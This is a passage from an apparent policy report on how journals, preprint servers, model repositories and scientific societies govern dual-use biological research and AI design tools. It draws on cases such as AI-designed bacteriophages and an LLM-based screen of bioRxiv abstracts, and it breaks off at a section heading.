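Biosecurity specialists have begun to make such repairs more routine. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe how the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of worrying sequences, now coordinates responses to weaknesses in screening software. They note that the most commonly studied weaknesses tend to affect several tools at once. A scientist who warned only one company before publishing could therefore expose its competitors. A working paper from RAND's Meselson Center addresses the earlier decision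 of whether to disclose a finding at all. Many institutions have no systematic way to decide, so the paper offers scientists, funders and research managers a tiered assessment.

The antibody model has no such fix, because nobody can patch people's immune systems the way a company patches its software. Its predictions would also lose value quickly while the editor waited, since the virus would keep changing. The team would do better to publish the paper promptly, with its methods and accuracy, and offer the model through a hosted service that vaccine developers could use from the first day. It could decide whether to release the weights after independent scientists had tested what the model can do.

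## What happens when research is released outside journals?

The antibody team can release its work without a journal's permission. It could post its paper on a preprint server, its code on GitHub and its model weights on Hugging Face in one afternoon, and submit the paper to a journal a month later or not at all.

At the National Academies workshop in April 2025, Anthony Gitter contrasted two routes to publication. On the journal route, a publisher screens the manuscript, reviewers assess it, and the authors usually release their AI model when the final paper appears. On the open route, a preprint server screens the manuscript and posts it straight away, and any reviews come later. The authors can release the model before they submit, alongside the preprint or any time afterwards, on almost any website.

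Editors and reviewers still have a role when research is released openly, but the authors control the timing. If an editor asks the antibody team to remove its predictions, a version that includes them may already be online. Gitter still wanted openness to be the default, with controlled access only where there was a very specific need for it. He also wanted developers to consider the risks long before release, because the potential harm might sometimes be a reason not to do the research at all.

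### Companies that publish on their own sites

Some developers use neither route. Gitter said that many people who build these tools don't care about publications and have "completely sidestepped this entire process" by posting models and results on their own websites. A journal's dual-use policy has no effect on them.

When research is released outside journals, the developer's own rules are the main check. EvolutionaryScale, for example, has a written Responsible Development Framework. Staff first test a model on a fixed set of risk-related tasks, such as predicting the structure of viral proteins, and measure how much precautions such as leaving out some training data reduce its ability. Outside experts then consider whether the model makes harm more likely or misuse easier, and whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. If the company decides precautions are needed, it can filter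 out certain sequences, release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted partners or offer it only through an API.

The company weighs benefits against risks much as Springer and PLOS do for papers. It has better information than a journal editor, because its staff can run the model before release, while an editor normally has only the authors' description. But the company also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and nobody outside can overrule its decision. If it withholds a model, a competitor with no such framework can release a similar one the same week.

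### What preprint servers check

Preprint servers screen manuscripts quickly before posting them. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, does this in two steps (bioRxiv, 2022). Staff first check that the submission is complete, within the server's scope and free of details that could identify patients, and software checks for plagiarism. Volunteer scientists, called affiliates, then mainly consider whether the manuscript is biological research and whether posting it as a preprint could harm the public.

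Anyone in this process can refer a worrying manuscript to the server's content team, who may bring in the founders, individual affiliates or outside advisers. They can return it to the authors with their concerns, or decline it if they think it should be peer reviewed before release. The whole process usually takes 24 to 48 hours, or longer if a manuscript needs discussion.

bioRxiv turns away about 5 percent of submissions. That figure covers every reason for refusal, including papers on the wrong subject, so it doesn't show how often affiliates see a security risk. The example of harm that bioRxiv gives is a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer, which would be dangerous because it was wrong. Sending such a paper to peer review makes sense, since reviewers may find the error. A hazardous paper may have no error to find. Declining it still gains some time, and the next person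 to read it may be an editor with a dual-use policy, but the authors can also put the file on their own website that evening.

One of bioRxiv's ordinary rules may incidentally help with security. The server doesn't accept step-by-step protocols on their own, and software tools must be presented in a research article with data. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists detailed protocols for engineering the COVID-19 virus among the pandemic research most open to misuse. However, the rule doesn't stop authors from including detailed methods in a research article.

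medRxiv, the sister server for health research, works in a similar way. Its volunteers are clinicians and health professionals, and medRxiv (2022) gives them the same question about public harm. Its general guidance is more explicit than bioRxiv's account. medRxiv lists studies describing dual-use research of concern among the material that could endanger the public, next to work that might undermine accepted advice on infection or vaccines. Screening there typically takes two to four days.

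arXiv is the usual choice for computer scientists, and it has a section for quantitative biology, so the antibody team might well post there. Its volunteer moderators mainly consider whether a paper is a genuine scholarly contribution in the right subject category. How far they consider biological misuse is less clear. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, an undated forum post proposing to offer the servers staff, software or money for this purpose, quotes Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv. He said that screening for dual-use papers was desirable and "already happens to an extent", and that arXiv and his own servers communicate regularly.

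All these checks depend on who reads the manuscript. A virologist might immediately see why the antibody model warrants questions, but a machine learning specialist might see a well-built predictor and approve it within minutes. Neither would normally check the model's weights, which are hosted on a different site from the manuscript.

Musunuri and colleagues nevertheless saw an opportunity in preprint servers. A few large servers host most life-science preprints, so a change at those few would cover far more papers than a change at any one journal. At a minimum, they wanted servers to give authors guidance and ask them to disclose any dual-use review, then move towards biosecurity screening where necessary. They admitted that nobody knows how reliably peer review catches dual-use risks, but argued that preprints remove even that late check and that many countries have little in its place.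 Of the ten countries they listed with large numbers of papers on COVID-19, six, including China, Germany and France, scored zero on an index of dual-use oversight and DNA synthesis screening.

### Code and model repositories

Code and model repositories usually have no equivalent of the affiliates. Anyone with an account can immediately make a file public on GitHub or Hugging Face, and the host generally acts only if somebody complains. By then other people may have copied the file, and often more than one site offers it. For example, according to CAS, the research-indexing division of the American Chemical Society, the chip company NVIDIA distributes the DNA model Evo 2 together with the non-profit Arc Institute, which built it with NVIDIA's help. CAS also notes that a few models for generating genomes have been described only in preprints but already have public code and weights, so anyone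 can use them before a journal has accepted a paper on them.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

The best-known recent preprint of this kind is *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which describes 16 working viruses that a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed with AI. They are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team posted the preprint on bioRxiv on 17 September 2025, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*.

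*Science* has since published the work, on 6 August 2026, as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). The team had submitted the paper to *Science* on 12 September 2025, five days before the preprint appeared, so it was not trying to avoid a journal. By the time the editors accepted the paper on 2 June 2026, the preprint had been public for more than eight months.

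The team reduced the risk mainly through its choice of subject. It used Evo 1 and Evo 2, whose developers had kept viruses that infect people, other animals and plants out of the training data. It trained the models further on about 15,000 sequences from one family of small bacteriophages, and used a phage that scientists have studied for decades as its template. The host was a harmless strain of *E. coli*. The team had nearly 300 designs made, and about one in 18 worked.

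King and colleagues withheld very little. The training data and code are on Zenodo, a public archive, and the code is also on GitHub. The further-trained models are on Hugging Face, and the genomes of the new phages are in GenBank, the public database of genetic sequences. Anyone who wants other materials has to ask the team.

King and colleagues acknowledge that designing whole genomes raises biosafety and biosecurity questions, and they advise other teams to consult specialists in both throughout a project. They also write that leaving out the data prevents the original Evo 2 model from designing viruses that infect people. In a commentary that *Science* published with the paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the exclusion "commendable" but said users could partly get round it by training the model further, according to Scientific American's *AI just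 created a virus not found in nature*. They considered it an open question how easily and how completely users could do this. Black and colleagues had answered a small part of that question with an experiment that restored some of Evo 2's ability to predict how human viruses behave, although predicting a virus's traits is a different task from designing a virus that works.

Inglesby and Hanke also argued that nobody should use this kind of method to generate genomes of pathogens that infect people, animals or plants (CIDRAP, *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*). They wanted developers to keep sensitive viral sequences out of training data, and bodies such as NIH and WHO to provide new oversight. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done* argues for working openly, but accepts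 that designed viruses could be misused or have unintended ecological effects.

Both positions are easier to hold about future work than about this paper. The phages infect only bacteria, and the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out. An editor would have had little reason to withhold the results. The worry is what other people could do with the method, and *Science* lost most of its control over that when the preprint appeared in September 2025. If the editors had cut the methods in 2026, readers could still have found them in the preprint.

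Reviewers for *Science* still examined the research, and the journal commissioned or accepted a critical commentary from two biosecurity specialists. It published the paper with an MDAR checklist, the form on which authors answer questions about dual-use oversight. The preprint also received a public review through PREreview, a platform where scientists comment on preprints. Reviews done after a preprint is public can correct mistakes, but they come too late to keep a dangerous method private.

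### Sharma and colleagues' scan of bioRxiv

Sharma and colleagues tried to find out how much worrying material is already on bioRxiv. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Collected from bioRxiv | 52,713 |
| Contained a term on the keyword list | 2,361 (4.5 percent) |
| Scored by a language model | 1,000 |
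| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |

The keywords came mainly from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The list includes commonly studied pathogens, such as influenza A virus. The team took the 1,000 most recent matching preprints and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC and three concerned PEPPs. The team devised the other five to pick up technical details that might help someone misuse a dangerous agent.

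The model scored each abstract three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A preprint was flagged if its average score on any criterion reached 3. In total, 142 preprints were flagged under the PEPP criteria, 114 under the DURC criteria and 53 under the team's own criteria. Many were flagged under more than one set, and 13 under all three.

A score of 3 is a fairly low bar. The model's instructions define it as partial direct evidence of a concern, or clear evidence from context. Using an animal common in studies of airborne spread could count as contextual evidence, even if the abstract never mentioned airborne spread. Sharma and colleagues caution that a flag doesn't mean a preprint is dangerous or its authors careless. *PLOS Pathogens* later published one flagged study, which examined how a bat coronavirus related to the COVID-19 virus infects cells. PLOS has a dual-use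 policy, so either nobody there considered the study a concern or the editors thought the benefits were greater.

#### The control sets

To check that the model wasn't assigning high scores at random, the team also scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that had not matched a keyword and 500 random arXiv papers. Averaged over all 17 criteria, the scores were 0.001 for the arXiv papers, 0.020 for the unmatched bioRxiv preprints, and 1.162 for the preprints that had matched a keyword.

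The controls show that the scoring can separate papers about dangerous pathogens from papers about other things. Editors have the harder task of separating a dangerous paper about a pathogen from the many useful ones, and the controls don't test that. They also don't show that the keywords missed little. An average score of 0.020 across 500 preprints and 17 criteria adds up to 170 points, enough for several preprints to have scored a 3 on at least one criterion. If only five had, that would imply about 500 more among the roughly 50,000 preprints that the keywords excluded. That is nearly as many as the team would have flagged if it had scored all 2,361 keyword matches and kept flagging them at the same rate.

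The scores also depended heavily on the model. When the team gave the keyword-matched preprints to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the average score was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. If a preprint server set its threshold with GPT-4.1 and later switched to gpt-oss-120b, most of its flags could disappear even if the preprints hadn't changed.

#### How far to trust the result

GPT-4.1's agreement between runs was too low for even tentative conclusions on nine of the 17 criteria. The open-weight model's agreement was too low on 12, although the study's summary implies only seven. Both models were inconsistent in judging whether an abstract described a way to make or obtain a dangerous agent, one of the things a screener would most want to know. Even good agreement would not have shown that the scores were right, since a model can make the same mistake in all three runs. Checking accuracy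 would require a large set of abstracts that experts had already judged, which the team did not have.

The study also labels the criteria inconsistently. The sixth DURC criterion is about which tissues a pathogen infects in the charts of scores, but about evading immunity in the table of agreement. The fourth is host range in one place and transmissibility in the other. Readers can't be sure which concern some of the agreement figures describe. Peer reviewers would probably have asked the team to fix this, but the study is itself a preprint and describes the work as ongoing.

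The team read only titles and abstracts, but the details that would help somebody misuse a study are usually in the methods, supplements and code. The team could therefore have overestimated the risk of a paper that has an alarming abstract but no details useful for misuse, or underestimated the risk of one that has a dull abstract but links to a hazardous dataset.

The keyword step is the weakest part for AI work, because the abstract of a general protein model may not name any listed pathogen. It would probably have screened out the bacteriophage preprint too, since that abstract describes a harmless phage and a common laboratory bacterium. It would keep the antibody model if the virus was influenza, but might not if the virus was less notorious.

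The study is good evidence that abstracts on bioRxiv often touch on subjects covered by dual-use policies, but weak evidence about how many of those preprints should worry anyone. The team has published its annotated dataset, which will let other scientists check the team's judgements. A list of the highest-scoring preprints could also save a malicious reader some searching, although everything on it was already public.

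### Why automated screening raises so many false alarms

Even a much more accurate tool would raise mostly false alarms, because worrying papers are rare. Suppose a server receives 50,000 preprints in a year, 25 of them of real concern, and its software catches 90 percent of the worrying ones and correctly passes 95 percent of the rest. It would flag about 2,500 harmless preprints and about 23 worrying ones. These figures are invented, and the accuracy is probably generous.

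The software would catch about 22 of the 25 worrying preprints and miss two or three. It would also flag 5 percent of the other 49,975, which is about 2,500 harmless papers. Only one flag in 112 would be real. Reducing the error rate on harmless papers helps a great deal:

| Harmless papers wrongly flagged | False alarms in a year | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 2,500 | 1 in 112 |
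| 1 percent | about 500 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.1 percent | about 50 | about 1 in 3 |

Whether 2,500 false alarms are too many depends on what the server does with flagged papers. If it refused them all, it would turn away one harmless biology preprint in 20, mostly from infectious disease researchers. If a person spent half an hour on each flag, the work would take about 1,260 hours, or roughly 32 weeks for one full-time screener. Flags would arrive at a rate of about seven a day. A large server could manage that with some funding, though it might struggle to find people who can judge a flagged paper in half an hour. Screeners may also stop reading carefully after the first hundred false alarms.

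Authors could also learn to evade the software. A team that knew which terms triggered a check could describe its work more vaguely in the abstract and keep the details for the supplement. Software is therefore better at catching authors who haven't thought about misuse than those who want to hide the risk. Careless authors are probably far more common, so the software could still be worthwhile.

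Sharma and colleagues suggest an easier first step: preprint servers could add a checkbox for authors to declare dual-use content. This would have the same weakness as journals' declarations. They also propose that university biosafety committees use screening software to decide which projects an expert should look at first. A false alarm would take some of the committee's time but would not delay a finished paper.

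### Do stricter journals push work elsewhere?

Sharma and colleagues say that researchers can avoid journals that are stricter about misuse by releasing their work on platforms with looser oversight or none. They cite earlier work for this but do not measure how often it happens, and no study appears to have done so.

Most recorded cases involve authors moving from one journal to another. *PLOS ONE* published the horsepox paper after other journals had reportedly turned it down. An editor rejected a manuscript on how to confuse smallpox tests, and another journal printed it. These cases show that a determined author can find another outlet, but not that a strict policy drives many authors away before they submit, or that those authors go to preprint servers.

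The growth of preprints isn't evidence that dual-use policies are driving research away from journals, either. Scientists post preprints to share results sooner and get credit for them, and most have no dual-use policy to avoid. The bacteriophage team posted its preprint within days of submitting to one of the journals that had promised in 2003 to review papers for security risks.

Academics also have a strong reason to keep dealing with journals. Papers in prestigious journals get more attention, as Musunuri and colleagues note, and scientists often need them for jobs and grants. A university team is likely to accept a few questions about misuse, though it may be less willing to accept a six-month delay. The developers Gitter described have no interest in journal papers, so they would not have submitted their models under any policy. Stricter policies are probably most likely to drive away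 people who would like a journal paper but don't depend on it, such as scientists at companies.

Researchers could test some of this with data that already exist. bioRxiv records whether a journal later published each preprint, and which journal. Sharma and colleagues collected this information but did not report what became of the 232 flagged preprints as a group. If flagged preprints reached journals less often than similar preprints on the same pathogens, or ended up in journals without a dual-use policy, that would suggest some displacement but not prove it, because the flagged papers might be weaker. A better test would count a journal's submissions on dangerous pathogens before and after it introduced a strict policy, and compare them with those of a similar journal that made no change.

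## What do scientific societies and academies contribute?

A scientist who avoids journals may still belong to a society, speak at its conferences or have trained with people who do. Societies and academies can therefore influence work that no editor sees, even before it starts. But they usually have less power than an editor over someone who ignores them.

A society can run journals, adopt a code of conduct, train its members, set conference rules, give expert advice and speak for its field to government. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which has more than 37,000 members, does all of these. It has the most direct power over dual-use research through its journals, because its editors can refuse a paper.

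### What ASM's code requires

The ASM (2021) code of ethics has seven guiding principles and nine rules of conduct. One guiding principle obliges members to discourage any use of microbiology against human welfare, including biological weapons and bioterrorism, and to alert the public or the authorities to misuse. The rules of conduct cover matters such as research misconduct, conflicts of interest and harassment, but none mentions weapons or dual-use research.

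This division may affect whether anyone can enforce the weapons clause. Under ASM's *Code of Ethics* (2005), a complainant had to send the president a signed letter citing the rules of conduct that the member had broken. If the president thought the complaint could be valid, at least three members investigated and the ethics committee decided. The accused could appeal, and the society published the names of members it expelled. The weapons clause was a guiding principle then too, not a rule, so a complaint based only on that clause might have failed at the first step. However, one rule bound members to the whole code. The 2021 version is slightly broader because it requires members to take responsibility for reporting breaches of the whole code, not just the rules.

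Even so, the clause is about people who use microbiology to do harm. The team with the antibody model wants to help vaccine developers, so it could release its model weights without breaking the code. Expulsion is also a mild penalty, because a microbiologist doesn't need ASM membership to run a laboratory.

ASM's publication standards also apply to talks at its meetings. This could matter for dual-use research, since Fouchier described his H5N1 results at a conference in Malta months before *Science* published them. ASM's separate rules for events have clearer penalties, including removal, bans from future events and loss of membership, but they cover behaviour at the event, not the science.

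Dual-use research has not been prominent in ASM's recent ethics work. ASM (2020) said its ethics policies had focused on scientific misconduct and journal publishing until 2017, when it began adding topics such as sexual harassment. The published highlights of its ethics committee's 2024 report include sessions on AI and a tool for finding duplicated images, but nothing on dual-use research. ASM's journals handle dual-use papers separately, so the omission doesn't show that the society ignored the subject.

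Other societies have borrowed the wording. The Philippine Society for Microbiology's *Code Of Ethics* contains almost the same weapons clause. The International Union of Microbiological Societies used its *Code of Ethics* to record its support for ASM's code, presented at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in June 2005, and to argue that self-regulation had worked well in areas such as research ethics. However, copying a clause takes little effort and doesn't show that members of either society behave differently.

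### The Tianjin Guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a template for codes of conduct, began as a model code for biologists that China and Pakistan submitted to a 2016 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked with the partnership in 2021 to adapt the code. About 20 international experts gave their views at two online workshops. The Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* describes the partnership as a network of 140 science academies and reports that the US State Department supported the work.

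China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, sent the finished text to the Secretary-General. It has ten principles, several of them directly relevant to publication:

- Scientists should consider possible biosecurity concerns at every stage of their research.
- Scientists and journals should balance the benefits of sharing results against the potential harm.
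- Scientists should have regular ethical training, and experts from the social sciences and humanities should help shape it.
- Institutions should set up ways to find and reduce risks in research and in how they share it.

The Tianjin principles apply to biological data as well as to products and equipment, but they don't mention AI. They were written for each country or institution to adapt to its own rules. Nobody signs up to them, so nobody can be expelled for breaking them. Brian Rappert's classification, which the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosecurity Codes* reproduces, distinguishes codes that state ideals, codes that advise people how to act and codes that legal or professional bodies enforce. The Tianjin text combines ideals with advice and leaves enforcement to whoever adopts it.

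The InterAcademy Partnership approved the guidelines after a review by its own committees, and Cicero, Yuan and colleagues (2022) urged the treaty's members to endorse them that November. Tianjin University reports that Peter McGrath of the partnership's secretariat counted more than 150 national institutions as supporters, and that representatives of Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba spoke in favour. The partnership has about 150 member academies, so most of the institutions counted may have supported the text through their membership. More than 60 academies endorsed an earlier biosecurity statement that the partnership published in 2005, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023).

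There is much less evidence that anyone has changed their practice. The most concrete example comes from Tianjin University, which helped write the guidelines. Xue reports in *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers* that the university offered courses on biosafety, professional ethics and biosecurity law for 1,200 students. In 2023 the courses attracted students of automation, microelectronics and architecture as well as the life sciences. That is encouraging, because some future model builders will study engineering and never enter a biology laboratory. But the example doesn't show what the students did after the courses.

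### The protein designers' promises

In March 2024, protein designers published a set of commitments specifically about AI. The idea came from a summit that the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held in October 2023. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially signed, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. A week after the launch, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories, and by April 2025 there were 186.

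The signatories include David Baker, whose institute developed RFdiffusion, and Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft. GeekWire noticed that Google DeepMind's researchers were missing from the early signers, but two people from the company were on the list by April 2025. Everyone signed as an individual, and UW Medicine stresses that a signature does not mean the person's institution agrees. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) mentions that company staff signed and accurately calls them individual signatories, so their signatures do not commit the company itself.

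In *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), the signatories made ten voluntary commitments. Among other things, they agreed to:

- buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders to the industry standard
- help improve that screening
- evaluate their software for safety and security risks, and try to reduce any meaningful ones
- discuss the field's risks at regular, secure meetings
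- report concerning research practices
- explain the risks as well as the benefits of their work

The document gives examples of how to keep each promise but lets each signatory do so in whatever way is "appropriate for them". It doesn't name anyone to check compliance or receive complaints, and it has no penalties. A laboratory's invoices would make the promise about buying DNA fairly easy to check, but the promise to evaluate software is much harder to check because the developer decides which risks are meaningful. If the antibody team had signed, it could test its model, conclude that the risks were small and release the weights without breaking the promise.

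The nearest thing to an outside check is the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public log of what developers of biological tools say and do about dual-use risk. According to its entry for AlphaFold 3, last updated in July 2025, the developers consulted experts, evaluated the tool for dual-use risk and publicly acknowledged that risk. However, the log covers organisations rather than the individuals who made the protein design commitments. It also relies on outside analysis of developers' actions, and a record of an evaluation doesn't show how good the evaluation was.

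Many of the signatories wanted the main controls to be on DNA manufacture. Baker called this "the appropriate place to regulate" in an interview, according to OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*. This would put much of the burden on DNA companies instead of on the people who write design software. The signatories took on some of it themselves by agreeing to limit the release of tools with serious risks that they cannot resolve. They met again in January 2025, and the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* report recommended work on better DNA screening and on assessing the risks and benefits of design tools.

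### Does training work?

Training could reach scientists before there is a manuscript to review. Evidence from biologists suggests that a lot of training is still needed.

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 researchers at a prestigious US university who directly alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Most felt responsible for dealing with the risks of their work and thought well of their efforts, yet most also fell short of official guidance and codes of conduct. The survey covered one university and did not test a training course, so it can't show whether these researchers would have done worse without the guidance. It also left out people who work only on computers, whom biosafety training is less likely to reach.

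*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports similar findings from earlier discussions with more than 40 Swiss life scientists. Few of them routinely considered biosecurity, though awareness was higher among those who handled dangerous pathogens or worked in synthetic biology. Participants thought scientists were the best people to judge the risks, and they were sceptical of laws and codes of conduct. They preferred discussion and awareness-raising, and some suggested a one-sentence pledge like the Hippocratic oath. Their wish to judge the risks themselves is awkward given how seldom most of them thought about misuse, but their advice about codes is plausible, because people can easily sign a long document and forget it.

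During the COVID-19 pandemic, Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online organisation for volunteer researchers, set up a board that wrote biosafety guidelines. According to *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, the guidelines seem to have helped the organisers exclude some projects. But one board member couldn't easily find them, and another said that nobody checked whether people followed them. These guidelines were about safety, but a code on dual-use research could fail in the same way.

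### Two fields with different habits

Biologists mostly meet dual-use rules through their university's biosafety committee and the journals they submit to. Many people who build AI models have no reason to deal with a biosafety committee, and they often publish at machine-learning conferences, where a paper counts as much as a journal article does in biology. If the antibody team came from a computer science department, it might submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest.

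NeurIPS introduced an ethics review in 2020. Authors complete a checklist with questions about possible harms from their work and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They can mark a question as not applicable, or answer "no" and explain why. Reviewers can flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers, who advise the conference organizers.

In one respect, this checklist suits the antibody model better than ASM's eight questions, because it prompts the team to think about releasing the model itself. But its examples are language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. A team that predicts virus mutations might not realise that the checklist applies to its work, and the reviewers might not either. The conference handles thousands of papers on a fixed timetable, which leaves little time to find a virologist. Authors can also post a preprint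 before the review ends.

The International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) is better placed to bring the two fields together, since its members use computers to study biology. It is connected to *PLOS Computational Biology*, which it launched with PLOS in 2005. Authors who submit there have to answer PLOS's question about dual-use research of concern. But papers from the society's main conference usually appear in Oxford University Press's *Bioinformatics*, so PLOS's policy doesn't cover them.

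The antibody team could therefore get a question written for projects that somebody has already reviewed, or one whose examples are chatbots and image generators. It could answer either honestly without anyone asking how well the model predicts immune escape. Hurst and Bobier's audit found a similar difference between journals, with relevant policies much less common in AI than in the life sciences.

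### Advice from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium

Societies can also help governments and editors understand a technical problem. In September 2025, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit whose members design and build biological systems, published *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera and Mackelprang, 2025). The paper compares the main ways of controlling AI design tools and considers how each would burden legitimate scientists.

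They concluded that managed access does not suit most current biological design tools. It is costly, as Jaime Yassif had told the April 2025 workshop, and developers are poorly equipped to decide which applicants to trust. Users who cannot get the weights also can't fine-tune a model for their own purposes. Nobody has described the threats clearly enough to determine which tools need restricting.

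Restrictions can also interfere with peer review. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the reviewers had been unable to see the code. Users could initially run only ten predictions a day, and the group expected other scientists to waste time rebuilding the tool.

In 2024, Carter and colleagues recommended a managed access platform for such tools. The EBRC paper, for which Rivera interviewed Sarah Carter, differs from that recommendation mostly on timing. Rivera and Mackelprang also expect riskier tools before long, and they want the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to build facilities that could host them under tiered access. That would remove much of the cost to universities, which was one of Rivera and Mackelprang's main objections.

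They were also sceptical of rules based on how much computing a developer uses to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data if training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10<sup>23</sup> and would have exceeded the threshold. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10<sup>20</sup>, about 645 times less, and would have been exempt, even though it can design entirely new proteins and may therefore be more open to misuse. In a public comparison of 72 models that predict the effects of mutations, a small, simple one called GEMME came tenth, ahead of some much larger models.

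Rivera and Mackelprang would rather base the rules on what a model can do, as Pannu and colleagues proposed. They asked the White House to define narrowly which computational pathogen research would need review before funding and before release. But the July 2026 policy did not cover most purely computational work.

Many of EBRC's members would welcome the paper's conclusions, but it did not simply repeat their views. Some protein designers had argued at the January 2025 workshop that a digital design is not itself a hazard. Rivera and Mackelprang replied that better tools may soon need far less laboratory testing, and that it is better to catch a threat at the design stage than after someone has made it.

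National academies give this kind of advice on a larger scale, and other groups then use it. In July 2025, for example, ASM (2025) cited the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) in a letter to NIH and suggested that funders consider policies to stop AI from giving sensitive biological information to bad actors. Such policies might include limiting some data to trusted users and preventing AI products from answering risky prompts.

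### The Asilomar anniversary meeting

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety conditions for work with genetically modified bacteria. The meeting is still the standard example of scientists regulating themselves. About 300 people met there in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary, and AI in biotechnology was one of the themes.

They produced 27 statements, which the organisers called entreaties. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the university has archived them as a reference for policymakers and the public. Each entreaty needed at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, so one could appear with support from about a tenth of those present. This let minority views into the record,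 but it also means readers can't treat any one entreaty as the position of the meeting, let alone of biologists in general.

A participant writing for NC State said that no consensus emerged but valued the discussion of trust and responsibility. Inf'OGM (2025), a French group critical of genetic engineering, considered the lack of a joint statement a failure. An account published by GMWatch, another critical group, complained that most participants worked in biotechnology even though the organisers had aimed to gather diverse voices. The concern is fair for a meeting on governing biotechnology, although people outside the field would also have needed the expertise of those within it.

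The 1975 meeting had a much narrower subject. Its participants could agree on how to contain a particular kind of experiment in their own laboratories. The 2025 meeting covered several technologies and a much wider range of professions, and its conclusions would not have bound many of the companies developing AI models.

A separate conference at Asilomar in April 2026 produced *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), which drew on discussions among more than 100 experts. But the conference secretariat adopted the principles, so they don't show how many of the experts agreed with each one.

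### Do societies protect the public or their members?

Societies have a conflict of interest when they advise on rules for their own members. In July 2025, ASM (2025) wrote to the director of NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of research grants under Executive Order 14292. ASM said NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. The day after the new US policy came out in July 2026, ASM (2026) objected that the policy's definitions were broad and unclear while its penalties were high.

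The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who criticised the society's journal over the H7N1 paper in 2014, sees this as part of a pattern. In *More ASM propaganda*, he calls ASM a staunch supporter of dangerous gain-of-function research. He is not neutral either, since he writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of such work.

ASM's members stood to lose grants, so its objections may partly reflect self-interest. But the tuberculosis complaint was specific enough for NIH to check, and patient groups signed the letter alongside scientific societies. Some scientists who wanted stricter rules also found the 2026 policy vague. The society's advice on AI is harder to assess, because blocking risky prompts would mainly affect AI companies, while limits on biological data would also affect ASM's members.

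The criticism about enforcement is stronger. ASM's weapons clause is separate from its rules of conduct, the Tianjin Guidelines have no members to discipline, and nobody checks whether the protein designers keep their promises. A person planning an attack would ignore all three. A company that publishes models on its own website could also ignore them, unless its staff had signed a commitment or cared what their colleagues thought.

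Supporters of codes and training reply that most scientists are not trying to cause harm, and that a norm can change a project while it is still easy to change. One speaker who summarized a 2018 National Academies workshop on dual-use research said that the publication stage is too late. In a public comment announced by Rosetta Commons (2025), members of its community of tool builders warned the US government that even non-binding guidance can change research through the incentives and precedents it creates. They meant this as a reason for caution, but it also suggests that a voluntary code could matter if funders and employers start to expect people to follow it.

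By the time Sean Ekins had a paper to submit about his exercise with toxic molecules, his model had already generated them, so an editor could only have decided what to print. A short course might have led him to ask for advice before running the model, but a course for microbiologists would probably never have reached the head of a drug discovery company.

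## What further duties could journals and societies take on?

Most participants in the National Academies' April 2025 workshop expected few computational papers to need special treatment. They discussed a tiered system that would let nearly all papers pass quickly and reserve the strictest measures for the most serious threats. Each proposal below would supply part of such a system. Some come from the workshop, and others come from researchers who mostly wrote for governments, though journals could borrow their ideas.

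### A few questions for every author

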